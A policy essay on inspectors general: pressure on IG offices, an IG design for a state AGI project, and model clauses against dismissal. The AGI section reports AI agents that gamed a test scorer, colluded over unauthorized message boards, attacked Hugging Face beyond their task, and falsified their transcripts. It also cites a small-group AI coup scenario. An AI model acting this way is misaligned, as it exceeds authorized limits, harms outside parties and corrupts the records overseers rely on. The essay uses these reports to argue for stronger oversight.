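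Kirk sat in the IC IG's offices and attended its meetings but reported to Gabbard, according to a letter by Lynch (2025), then the acting senior Democrat on the House oversight committee. The IGs' council had warned the committee of "significant independence issues." After the IC IG's acting counsel asked what legal basis Kirk's appointment had, Gabbard decided to remove her within 48 hours, according to a letter from four Democratic members of Congress that Sen. Warner's office (2025) published.

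The Augusta Free Press reported that Tamara Johnson, the acting IC IG, told Congress about all this on May 28, which was 19 days after Kirk arrived. Gabbard claimed that Johnson had agreed to the counsel's removal. Johnson denied it and called the DNI's actions "contrary to law" and "never sufficiently explained." ODNI's biography of Kirk describes his work there as "business transformation and personnel reforms."

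Removing the counsel over Johnson's objection is very hard to reconcile with the IC IG's final say over staff "permanently assigned" to the office. Kirk's appointment is less clearly improper, because a DNI could argue that an adviser who reports to her is not permanently assigned to the IG. A new statute should bar anyone from working in the IG's office or opening its files unless the IG appointed and supervises them.

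An agency head could legitimately lend an IG someone to help with a reorganization if the IG asked for the help, directed that person's work and kept them out of the case files. Johnson had not approved Kirk's appointment, and Kirk did not report to her. Nobody has shown that he influenced an inquiry or saw a complaint. But Johnson was assessing the complaint about Gabbard in those weeks, and the four members of Congress feared for whistleblowers' confidentiality. Kirk later became ODNI's chief operating officer, responsible for its finances, records and security, all of which the IC IG may audit.

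Section 3033 leaves the DNI a less visible way to remove the IG's staff. The IC IG's authority over personnel excludes certain security decisions, which Fox told senators remain with the DNI. A DNI who revoked an auditor's clearance would end that person's work without the IG's consent. When an agency makes such a decision about an IG's staff, it should tell the committees at the time and give its reasons.

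#### Kirk at the Interior Department

In August 2026 the press reported that Kirk was already working in the Interior IG's office as a political appointee. Trump had by then nominated him to lead the office (Newhouse 2026, *Project 2025 contributor nominated for government watchdog position*). The office declined to comment on what it called a personnel matter. An environmental advocate told The Daily Beast that at least five investigation requests from members of Congress were waiting there (*Project 2025 Goon Secretly Installed in Ultra-Sensitive Role*).

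A White House spokeswoman said that Kirk had consistently shown "loyalty to the rule of law." KJZZ's *Project 2025 co-author considered as top Interior Department watchdog* (2026) reports that Kirk promised "absolutely independent oversight" at his hearing and that the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Lee, called him well qualified. The committee did not vote that day. In The Daily Beast's *Is This Trump's Latest Attempt to Cover Up His Reflecting Pool Debacle?*, Greenblatt objected that Kirk has no experience as an auditor, investigator or prosecutor, and wrote that in 20 years of oversight work he had never heard of a placement like the one at the IC IG. Greenblatt is not neutral about who gets his old job, but senators can check both claims against Kirk's résumé and the council's records.

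### Cutting or withholding money

At the start of October 2025 the administration cut off funds to the IGs' joint council. The council's website went offline, along with an archive of tens of thousands of IG reports and more than two dozen IG websites that carried information for whistleblowers, according to *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, from the left-leaning research group CBPP. A spokesman for the White House budget office said at the time that IGs had become corrupt and partisan. *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (The Daily Record, 2026) reported that the administration later released money at Congress's request. Even a short interruption can keep an employee from finding the right hotline when they need it.

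Congress sets the budgets of most IGs, so a President can only propose a cut. The President's 2027 budget would give Cabinet department IGs 12 percent less on average than they received in 2024. Piper notes that Congress has not let their average funding fall since 2024. The Transportation Department's IG office warned in its budget papers that a 13 percent cut would "substantially inhibit" its work.

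FHFA gets its money from fees on the companies it regulates rather than from Congress. By law, the fees must cover the agency's reasonable costs, including those of its IG. Each year the IG's office requests an amount and the agency transfers it. For fiscal year 2027 the office asked for $57.6 million and Pulte allowed $20 million, more than 60 percent below the office's 2026 budget, according to a letter from Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), who consider the cut unlawful.

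James Hodge, who was running the IG's office, warned the leaders of the oversight committees on September 30, 2026, a day before the new fiscal year, that he expected to lose 70 to 80 percent of the staff and to end essentially all criminal investigations. The office would lose about 40 investigators, according to Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026).

Pulte said the office cost more, as a share of its agency's spending, than comparable IG offices. That is a poor measure because the agency is small, but the office also investigates fraud against the companies the agency regulates, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have trillions of dollars in assets. The size of the cut and the likely loss of the investigators are well documented. The charge that Pulte acted in revenge is based on Allen's 2025 referral and on press reports that the office was still investigating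 Pulte.

Trump also made Pulte acting DNI in 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Makes Bill Pulte the Acting Director of National Intelligence*, so Pulte supervised the IC IG for a time. Jay Clayton became DNI on August 3. The DNI must show the committees the IC IG's own budget request, but the FHFA law evidently did not require Pulte to do the same for the FHFA IG. A drafter should go further and give the IG a separate budget line that the agency head cannot spend or withhold.

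### Shrinking the staff

An administration can shrink an IG's office without changing its budget, by leaving jobs unfilled or paying people to resign. According to Piper, the average Cabinet department's IG office lost 10 percent of its staff in Trump's first year, and the Treasury's lost 30 percent. By July 2026 the average loss since the end of 2024 had reached 19 percent, according to a later Partnership study reported in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse 2026).

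Some of this is ordinary reorganization, since the whole government was shrinking. But the Daily Record's figures show that IG offices lost 16.6 percent of their workforce between January 2025 and early 2026, a larger share than the government as a whole lost. The contrast is sharper at the Department of Homeland Security, where the White House proposed a 5.7 percent increase for the department in 2027 but 85 fewer employees for its IG. The White House acknowledged in the budget documents that the cut would affect the office's capacity for oversight and for audits that Congress requests, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*.

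Piper notes that the five offices with the steepest combined cuts had each lost their IG at the start of the administration and had no nominee. Defense and Health and Human Services, which had newly confirmed Trump appointees, faced much smaller cuts. The administration may be rewarding loyal IGs, or a confirmed IG may be better at defending a budget. Either way, vacancies and staff losses tend to occur together, so a committee that finds a vacancy should also check for staff losses, and vice versa.

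### Withholding cooperation

An agency can hinder an IG who still has money and staff by answering requests slowly. The EPA's chief of staff did this openly in 2019, and the acting IG at Education told Congress of stonewalling in 2025. FedScoop reported friction between the Department of Homeland Security and its IG, Joseph Cuffari, a Trump appointee who has written to Congress.

Fox's answers to the Senate show how a dispute over an IG's inquiry could stay inside the executive branch for months. If an official tried to stop an inquiry, Fox would first discuss it at the lowest possible level, then go to ODNI's general counsel, then to the component involved, and then to the DNI or the agency head. He would consider the dispute unresolved and notify the committees only if all these steps failed. Each step is sensible, but committees should ask IGs to notify them when such a dispute begins,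 even if it seems likely to end amicably.

### Blocking, changing or canceling reports

Fox told senators that, as he understood it, the DNI's power to prohibit an inquiry also covers issuing a report. Under that reading, a DNI could let the IC IG finish an inquiry and then block the report, although the committees would still receive notice of the prohibition.

A report can be softened without a formal order. In December 2025 the Social Security Administration's IG reported that callers waited less than ten minutes on average to reach an employee. An earlier draft also gave a "total wait time" of between 46 minutes and more than two hours. The Washington Post found from the file's version history that someone had deleted this passage just before publication, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things*.

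The magazine blames Trump's team in its headline, but the version history as described does not show who ordered the deletion or why. IGs routinely show drafts to the agency and may correct them afterwards. The two figures may also measure different things, which would have been a reason to print both with an explanation. A committee can detect such changes by asking for the draft sent to the agency, the agency's comments and the final text.

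*From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, August 2026) describes canceled reports and deleted web pages at IG offices. It reports that the Cabinet departments' IGs issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The offices had 19 percent fewer staff, so one would expect a drop in audits of about that size even without censorship. The fall in investigative reports is larger, but those months also included a government shutdown. The totals therefore do not show that anyone suppressed a finding. An IG may also have good reasons to cancel a project, such as weak evidence or a duplicate inquiry elsewhere, so the committee needs the reason for each cancellation.

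Reports can stop appearing without being canceled. FedScoop found that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had not posted a semiannual report for two cycles. Funding lapses had limited the office's work, and the reports must also go through the Secretary, who may not hold them for more than 30 days.

### Warning signs a committee can track

Committee staff can keep a simple table for each IG and update it every six months. The levels below are suggestions.

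| Sign | What to count | When to ask questions | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days vacant | Days since the last confirmed IG left | After 210 days, when the President owes Congress an explanation | The Senate is holding up a nominee |
| Share of staff lost | Staff now and on a fixed earlier date, for the IG's office and for the agency | The IG's office has shrunk faster than the agency | A few retirements in a small office |
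| Reports issued | Audits, inspections and investigations separately, plus canceled projects with reasons | Output falls faster than staff numbers | A shutdown, or one very large project |
| Access complaints | Requests that the agency refused or left unanswered for 30 days | The number rises, or drops to zero just after a new IG arrives | The new IG has settled the problem |
| Letters sent | Seven-day letters, drafts shown to the agency head, and direct reports to the committees | None arrive while the other signs get worse | The disputes ended without a letter |

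Letters to Congress need the most careful reading. Johnson and Hodge, neither of them a confirmed IG, both wrote when their offices were in trouble. Their letters were signs of damage, but also evidence that the offices could still reach Congress. If a new IG arrives and the letters stop, the committee should interview the career deputies before concluding that the trouble is over.

In a secret agency, staff numbers and most reports are classified, so the press cannot compile these figures as it did for the Cabinet departments. The intelligence committees would have to require them in the classified semiannual report. The committees should start while the IG and the agency are on good terms, because without earlier figures nobody can tell how much an office has lost.

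## Fitting an inspector general to a state AGI project

The United States has no publicly known state AGI project, meaning a government-run program to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work). Companies build the most advanced AI systems. Congress would therefore have to design an inspector general for such a project before it exists, or soon after hearing of it.

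### What the government has announced

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

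Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that in September Trump had promised a force modeled on the Space Force, a branch of the military. The group he announced is much smaller, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. Its charter, as The Wall Street Journal described it, covers a review of AI risks and of the government's systems for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group is also to recommend stronger federal responses under existing authorities. It has 120 days to write a report, which would be due around February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

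The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, but its programs continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. An executive order had required agencies to adopt the new term, which covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to Marine Corps guidance. A drafter should still define a state AGI project by what it does, such as training models above a certain size, so that renaming a program cannot remove it from the IG's jurisdiction.

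### Which inspector general could examine it

No IG covers the whole Super Intelligence Force. The IC IG can examine programs within the DNI's responsibility, which would include staff and money that Clayton's office lends to the group. But the White House has no statutory IG, and its lawyers could argue that Clayton leads the group as the President's adviser rather than as DNI. The IGs of the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management could each look at their own agency's part. An employee with a complaint might have no route to Congress, because a complaint must involve an intelligence activity to count as an urgent concern.

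This gap matters little while the group only writes recommendations, but would matter a great deal if the group began to direct a project or decide who may use its models.

For an actual project, the responsible IG depends on where the President puts it:

| Home of the project | IG with the best claim | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | The department's IG | The Secretary may block inquiries that touch intelligence or operational plans |
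| Energy Department, for instance at a national laboratory | The department's IG | Contractors run most of the laboratories and employ their staff |
| An intelligence agency | The agency's own IG and the IC IG | The DNI or the CIA Director may prohibit an inquiry, and the two IGs may disagree over who leads |
| A company under contract | The IG of the agency that signed the contract | The company's other work falls outside the contract |
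| A new office under the President | Possibly none | Only a few congressional leaders may hear of the project |

The Energy Department has one advantage because section 408 lets the Secretary of Defense, but not the Secretary of Energy, block inquiries.

The contract is probably the most realistic case, since companies already have the researchers, the computers and the models. It is also the easiest to hide from an IG. If a company trains a model with its own money and the government only buys access, an IG can examine the purchase and how officials use the model, but has little claim to see how the company trained it. Congress could require every such contract to let the IG read the training records and interview the company's staff.

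An IG's criminal referral to the Attorney General could now reach officials who support the project. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up its own AI task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force may ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. The task force is also the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Coordinating cases is a normal reason for such a rule, and nothing in Bracewell's account requires the task force to share cases with the White House group, but an IG could not count on keeping a referral from the project's supporters. A statute should require the IG to tell the committees about a referral on the day it goes to the Justice Department.

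### Fewer people who could object

Secret programs have usually needed many people, some of whom talked, but AI could change that. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes a hypothetical executive who gives himself and a few trusted researchers unrestricted access to the company's next model. With no oversight, the group begins to use the system for its own ends. A traditional coup requires many human conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them. The same could happen in a state project, where the few people with access might be officials instead of executives.

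*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their institutions, applies a similar argument to police forces, intelligence services and armies. A government cannot antagonize these forces too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so, and their members can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. Reporting to an IG is a milder use of the same discretion, so automation would weaken it too.

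Suppose that everyone in a program knows of an abuse, and that each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people in the program, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98 percent. With ten people, it is about 18 percent. The real drop could be steeper, because a leader who needs only ten people can choose the most loyal. But each of the ten would know more about the program than most of the 200 did, so a single report could be more valuable.

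AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are an unreliable replacement for these witnesses. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. An early sign of trouble was an outage on July 4, caused by the agents' heavy traffic, which prompted a security investigation, but agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

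Automation gives an IG one new advantage, because AI agents write down much of their reasoning as they work. An IG who can read those logs may find disagreements and motives that people would have kept out of the file. Officers in the CIA's interrogation program, for example, argued about its methods by phone while keeping their cables positive. The IG's office would have to search the logs itself, because there might be no employee to direct it to the relevant entries.

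### The records an investigator needs

The Hugging Face attack is a good test case for what this takes. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which they must break into software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a shared software store, and used it to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

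Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The table lists the records an IG would need in a state project and what happened with each in METR's investigation.

| Record | What an IG could learn from it | METR's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Whether anyone trained a model to favor a person or to hide its aims | How the behavior arose in training was out of scope |
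| Deployment records and retired models | Which models run where, and how they behave when the IG tests them | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so METR could not question it |
| Test results, including failed and canceled tests | Whether managers knew of a danger | The effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope |
| Instructions given to models | What people asked for | METR learned that the instructions allowed only the intended method |
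| Who commands the models | Whether each order leads back to an authorized person | Many agents took assignments from other agents |
| Computing use | Whether the project runs more than it reports | OpenAI withheld some quantities as trade secrets |
| Logs of agents' actions and reasoning | What happened, in what order and why | METR read about 1,300 transcripts, but they lacked exact times for each action |

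The row on command needs more than a list of user accounts. METR found that a single agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. To avoid responsibility, an official could say that no person gave the order. A state project should have to record who started each agent and what limits that person set.

An IG should also choose which logs to read. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. METR expanded and revised its report substantially each time it got more transcripts. OpenAI was forthcoming in this case, but a project with something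 to hide could have stopped at 285, and its investigators would have had trouble telling what they had missed.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The investigators could not examine the May message boards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions. The best argument for giving this work to an IG, and not only to outside experts, is that an IG with a legal right of entry doesn't need an invitation.

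#### Keeping the logs honest

The agents tried to falsify their own records because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such substitutions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot. It saw no agent delete past records but could not rule it out, since agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems by July 19 and OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20.

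In a separate report, METR (2026) says it looks for deceptive behaviors in agents, such as erasing evidence and choosing methods that lower the risk of getting caught. A human manager would have the same motives and better access. The project should therefore send a copy of every log, as the system writes it, to storage that the IG controls and that neither the agents nor their managers can change. The copies would also guard against innocent losses like the one on July 6, when OpenAI replaced the software store to fix a security problem and erased all the messages on the earlier board.

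### Months matter more

The complaint about DNI Gabbard took more than eight months to reach Congress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete doubles about every 4.7 months, or about 1.7 times in eight months. If an employee of a state project complained about a model that could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person a day, then at that rate the project would have replaced it by the time Congress heard with a model that could complete tasks that take more than three days.

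Some events would move too fast for even the fastest existing channel to Congress. The agent that started the main message board posted its first request for help on the night of July 8, and by the morning of July 11 agents were joining the attack on Hugging Face in large numbers. The last significant attack came on July 13. If an IG had sent OpenAI's head a seven-day letter on the night of the first message, the head could lawfully have waited until July 15 to forward it to Congress.

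A statute for a state AGI project could list a few events that the IG must report to committee leaders within a day. The list might include agents acting outside the systems assigned to them, anyone switching off or deleting logs, and anyone gaining privileged access without a recorded approval. Reports made this quickly would contain mistakes, so they should describe what happened and leave the explanation for later. The list should be short enough that members still read every report.

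### The case against a separate office

A dedicated IG for the project would add people to a program that officials want to keep small. Each new person could leak, and a store of training records and logs would attract foreign spies. These risks are a serious objection to copying the records to the IG's ordinary offices, but a weaker one if the investigators work on the project's premises. METR's team worked this way at OpenAI, where they read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while the company controlled what they published. The IG's copy of the logs could stay in the same building as the project, under separate locks.

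Officials would also object that an IG would slow the project. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," and in a race with China a few weeks of the best engineers' time could matter. METR's team spoke at some length with nine researchers while OpenAI was still investigating the attack. But an IG cannot order a project to stop, and could answer many questions from automatic logs instead of interviews. The objection is strongest against long inquiries that repeatedly take up the same few experts' time, so a statute could set target dates and let the project's head report to the committees any request that would delay critical work.

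The shortage of experts is the hardest problem. Few people can judge from training records whether a model has a hidden aim, and the project would be trying to hire the same people. Recruits from AI companies might also have to audit former colleagues, or might hope to return to their old employers. The IG would need to be able to pay above the usual government scales and to bring in outside specialists who hold clearances and are read in to the project.

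AI tools can help a small staff do more, but they need checking too. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's systems in its six days, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts too long for people to read in full. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. An IG should use at least one analysis model from a developer with no part in the project, run it on computers the project doesn't control, and have people read a random sample of the same logs.

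These drawbacks are a reason not to create a new IG for every AI program. If the project sits inside one department, a deputy to that department's IG, with reserved staff and money, would probably oversee it with less duplication. The department's IG would also depend less on the goodwill of the project's managers than an IG who oversees nothing else. A separate IG makes more sense if the project spans several agencies or reports directly to the President, because then no existing office can follow all of it. In either case, the duty to keep logs should take effect before the project trains its first model, because an IG appointed later could not recover missing records.

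## Drafting a shield against dismissal for that inspector general

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a President from dismissing the IG of a state AGI project. Congress can still keep the dismissal from hiding what the IG found or leaving the project without oversight, and the seven model clauses below are meant to do that. They could govern a new office or a deputy with reserved staff inside an existing one. Congress has created temporary single-subject offices before, which the Congressional Research Service calls special IGs, including one that oversaw the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

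The draft has no list of permitted reasons for removal. The House adopted one in the HEROES Act of 2020, as Garvey notes, but a court would now probably strike down such a list if it covered a presidential appointee.

### The seven clauses

#### Reasons and notice

> The President may remove the inspector general for any reason, but only 30 days after sending the intelligence committees detailed reasons specific to the case. A removal without this notice has no effect. During those 30 days, the inspector general keeps the post, pay, staff and access, and may brief the committees even while on leave.

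The clause gives the committees a specific claim to check and time to check it. Its first sentence is already law for the main intelligence IGs. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* shows that in December 2022 Congress added the duty to give detailed reasons to the statutes on the IC IG and the CIA's IG, as well as to the general law. The draft keeps those statutes' 2022 limits on placing an IG on leave, including 15 days' notice to the committees unless the President finds a threat.

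The second sentence is new and is a response to the e-mails of January 2025. The provision on reasons carries the least legal risk and the right to keep working carries the most, so a drafter should put each part in its own subsection and state that the others survive if a court strikes one down.

#### Succession by the career deputy

> If the inspector general leaves for any reason, including removal, or loses access, the career deputy takes over the same day. The President may name someone else only from the same office and after 30 days' notice. Nobody may dismiss the deputy from the career post except for misconduct or poor work.

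This clause keeps the office running under someone who knows the cases. The present rules, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, nearly do this. An IG may name a successor in writing in advance. While an IG is on leave, only a senior employee of the same office can replace the deputy, and only if the deputy can't serve. But after a death or resignation, the President may choose someone from any IG's office. The draft applies the stricter rule in every case. The career post also has a precedent in the CIA's statute, which requires its IG to build a "career cadre" large enough for continuity.

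The best support for protecting the deputy is Maurene Comey's victory over the Justice Department in October 2026, four months after *Slaughter*. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) ruled that Article II allows the civil service limits on dismissing federal prosecutors, whom the Attorney General appoints. He wrote that the government was trying to "upend" settled law on inferior officers, CBS News reported. A deputy IG does not prosecute anyone, so the deputy's case should be easier.

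The risk is still moderate. One district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and *Slaughter* left civil service protections open to challenge. Those protections also do not cover CIA employees, so the new statute must itself state the deputy's protection.

#### Automatic delivery of open case files

> Every week the office places a sealed copy of its open case files in each intelligence committee's vault. Each committee's security officer opens the copy when a removal notice arrives, when the inspector general leaves or loses access, or when 48 hours pass without word from the office. The chair and the senior minority member read the files first, and the full committee may read them after 30 days.

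A President who dismisses an IG to bury a case would then send that case to Congress. The closest precedent is a 2022 rule in the notes to the U.S. Code. Within 15 days after an IG is removed, transferred or put on leave, the acting IG must send the committees information on the office's open work. For each investigation, the acting IG must report the type of alleged offense, the quarter in which the investigation began, the part of the agency involved and whether the case is administrative, civil or criminal. The committees get no evidence, and the acting IG may be the person the President has just installed. The CIA's statute has no such rule.

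The draft requires the evidence to be delivered before anyone is dismissed. It needs three exceptions. Whistleblowers' names should be kept under a separate seal that can be opened only with their consent. Grand jury material should be left out. The full logs of the project's AI systems should stay in the project's building, with an index in the case files. The legal risk is moderate to high, because the President's lawyers would claim both executive privilege and control of classified information.

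#### A bar on spending

> No money may be spent on training or deploying a model while the project has neither an inspector general nor a lawful deputy at work. The same applies after a removal without notice, until the President withdraws the removal or gives notice and waits 30 days. Funding to guard, monitor and safely shut down the models continues.

This clause gives the people who want the project to succeed a reason to keep the office filled. Congress already forbids spending on some secret programs until four party leaders have been briefed. The Congressional Research Service cites quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work.

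The bar must depend on facts that anyone can check, or lawyers will argue around it, as Justice Department lawyers did with the spending rule on their IG's access to records. It must not depend on the IG's approval, because that would give the IG a part in running the project. A lawful deputy satisfies the clause, so the Senate can't halt the project by refusing to confirm an IG.

The risk is low to moderate. The government would argue that the bar punishes the President for using his removal power. The Constitution also limits what Congress can do through spending laws. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a rider that cut off the pay of three named officials.

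#### A separate budget line

The office has its own appropriation, equal to a fixed share of the project's money, and a 60-day reserve. The Treasury releases the office's money and the project's money on the same day. If the office's money is late, the money for training and deploying models is delayed too.

Under the U.S. Code, the CIA's IG has had a separate account in the intelligence budget since fiscal year 1991, and the committees see the IG's own request, as they do for the IC IG. But a separate account can still be small. If the IG received a fixed share of the project's budget, the agency head could not set the amount, which would have protected the FHFA's IG from Pulte's cut. That budget should include money the project pays to companies, or officials could shrink the IG's office by moving work to contractors. The legal risk is low, because Congress decides what to appropriate.

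#### A named right to sue

> The inspector general, the deputy, either chamber of Congress and either intelligence committee may sue to enforce these clauses. Three judges rule within ten days. If the President gave no notice, the judges order the project's officials to restore the inspector general's access.

Comey waited 467 days for her ruling and the IGs in *Storch* waited 243, so a right to sue does little to enforce a 30-day rule unless the courts also face a deadline. The 1985 deficit law in *Bowsher* sent challenges to a three-judge court, with direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The clause names chambers and committees as plaintiffs because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members generally can't sue over a loss of Congress's power. It also addresses the *Storch* ruling by letting Congress sue and directing the order at the officials who control the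 badges. The risk is moderate. Courts may treat the deadline as a request, and the Supreme Court may suspend an order, as it did in other dismissed officials' cases in 2025.

#### A second informant in the legislative branch

> An officer of Congress, chosen jointly by the leaders of both parties, may enter the project, read whatever the inspector general may read, and keep copies in the committees' vaults. The officer gives no instructions to anyone.

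The President can't dismiss this officer, so oversight continues even if someone loyal to the President takes over the IG's office. The position is modeled on the Comptroller General, whose office, GAO, may sue agencies for records, except those on activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A new statute should say that this exception doesn't apply to the project. The legal risk is low for the officer's protection from dismissal and moderate to high for access to records.

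### Which clauses work without the President

| What makes it work | Clauses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The President's compliance | Reasons and notice, succession, the second informant's access | He ignores the rule, or guards follow his order to keep people out |
| A court order | The right to sue, the deputy's job protection | The order comes late, or a higher court suspends it |
| An event | Delivery of files, the spending bar, the budget share | Officials block the weekly deposits, or pay the bills anyway |

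Some clauses that look automatic depend on compliance. If a complaint to the CIA's IG would create a conflict of interest for the Director, the statute requires it to go to the DNI instead, but only after the Director decides that the conflict exists.

Clauses triggered by an event should survive best. A President who ignores a notice rule loses nothing until a court acts, as *Storch* showed. Under the delivery clause, the files are in a building he doesn't control by the day of the dismissal, so to defeat it he would have to interfere earlier, while the IG is still in office and can tell the committees.

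Executive privilege is the most obvious objection. The President's lawyers would say that the files contain internal deliberations, and that he must be able to review them before Congress sees them. Harmon made a similar argument in 1977. Usually the executive holds the disputed papers and Congress has to sue for them. Under the draft, Congress would already have the papers, so the Justice Department would have to sue to keep them closed. The department did something similar in 1976, when it sued to stop AT&T from complying with a House subcommittee's subpoena for letters in which the FBI had asked for wiretaps. The appeals court declined to rule entirely for either side and pushed them toward a compromise. Even a compromise that opened only some of the files would give Congress more than a list.

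The President's control of classified information is a stronger ground. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced this control to his role as Commander in Chief. But *Egan* was about a worker's security clearance, and the Court said that judges hesitate to intrude in such matters unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, as the draft would. Under section 3091 of title 50, the National Security Act also gives no authority to withhold information from the intelligence committees on the ground that giving it to them would be an unauthorized disclosure. No court has decided whether a statute can require that classified files be given to Congress over a President's objection.

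He could also order the guards to stop the courier. The weekly deposit would then be missing, and the committees would know within 48 hours that something was wrong. A drafter could strengthen the clause by having a missed deposit also cut off the training money.

The spending bar is less secure than the delivery clause because it works only if officials obey it. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress hasn't provided, and officials who certify illegal payments can be personally liable. But the Attorney General decides whom to prosecute, and the President can pardon offenders. The bar would probably worry the President less than the project's accountants and contractors, who might have to repay the money.

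The delivery clause therefore looks like the best single protection, though its legal risk is among the highest in the draft. It preserves only what the IG has already found, so the draft relies on the deputy and the second informant to find the rest.

Justice Gorsuch suggested in *Slaughter* that a President would probably veto a law that reduced his power over agencies, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to enact the clauses. It should put them into the first law that funds the project, because the President will want to sign that law.

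### Four attempts to get rid of the inspector general

Suppose the IG is investigating a manager who let AI agents delete their logs. The comparison with present law uses the general IG statute, which gives Congress more here than the CIA's statute does.

**An e-mail without notice**

- **Day 0.** The White House e-mails the IG that the job is over, and the project cancels the IG's badge. The deputy takes over. The removal has no legal effect, and money for training stops. The IG calls the committees' security officers, who open the files.
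- **Day 1.** The committees' leaders read about the deleted logs. The IG and one committee sue.
- **Day 11.** The judges' deadline to restore the IG's access arrives. Suppose that the President now sends a proper notice.
- **Day 30.** The IG is still in office, unless a higher court has suspended the order, and will stay until day 41. Training resumes then at the earliest, unless the President withdraws the removal.

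Under present law, the committees should get the list of open work by day 15 if the acting IG sends it. They receive nothing else automatically, so Grassley and Durbin had to ask Trump for his reasons for the dismissals in January 2025.

**Notice plus leave**

- **Day 0.** The President sends detailed reasons, finds that the IG's presence is a threat and sends the IG home. The notice opens the files. Training continues, because the President gave notice and the deputy is at work.
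- **Days 1 to 29.** The committees compare the President's reasons with the case files and question both the IG and the deputy. If they doubt the finding of a threat, they can have a ruling by day 11.
- **Day 30.** The removal takes effect.

The President still removes the person he wanted to remove, which the Constitution probably guarantees him. Present law also does fairly well here. The committees would have the reasons, the finding and the list, but would have to judge the reasons without seeing the cases.

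**A loyal acting inspector general**

- **Day 0.** The White House gives the IG an hour to resign, as it did with Walpin in 2009, and the IG resigns. The deputy takes over and the files open. The President gives notice that he will install a loyal employee from the same office.
- **Days 1 to 29.** The deputy runs the office and briefs the committees on every open case.
- **Day 30.** The loyal employee takes over, and the deputy returns to the career post.

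The draft is weakest from day 30, when the weekly deposits may contain less and less, and no clause can make an acting IG want to investigate. The committees can ask what happened to each case they have already read, and the second informant can look for new ones. The draft bars candidates from outside the office because a small office may contain nobody loyal to the President.

Under present law, the president could choose an acting replacement from any IG's office after 30 days' notice. The committees wouldn't be entitled to the list, because the duty to provide it applies only when an IG is removed, transferred or placed on leave, and this IG resigned.

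**No dismissal, but no money**

- **Day 0.** It is October 1, the start of the fiscal year. The Treasury releases the project's money, but the White House budget office holds back the IG's share. Money for training stops, and the reserve pays the IG's staff.
- **Day 1.** The IG tells the committees the exact amount and sues.
- **Day 11.** The judges' deadline arrives.
- **Day 30.** The office still has all its staff and half of its reserve.

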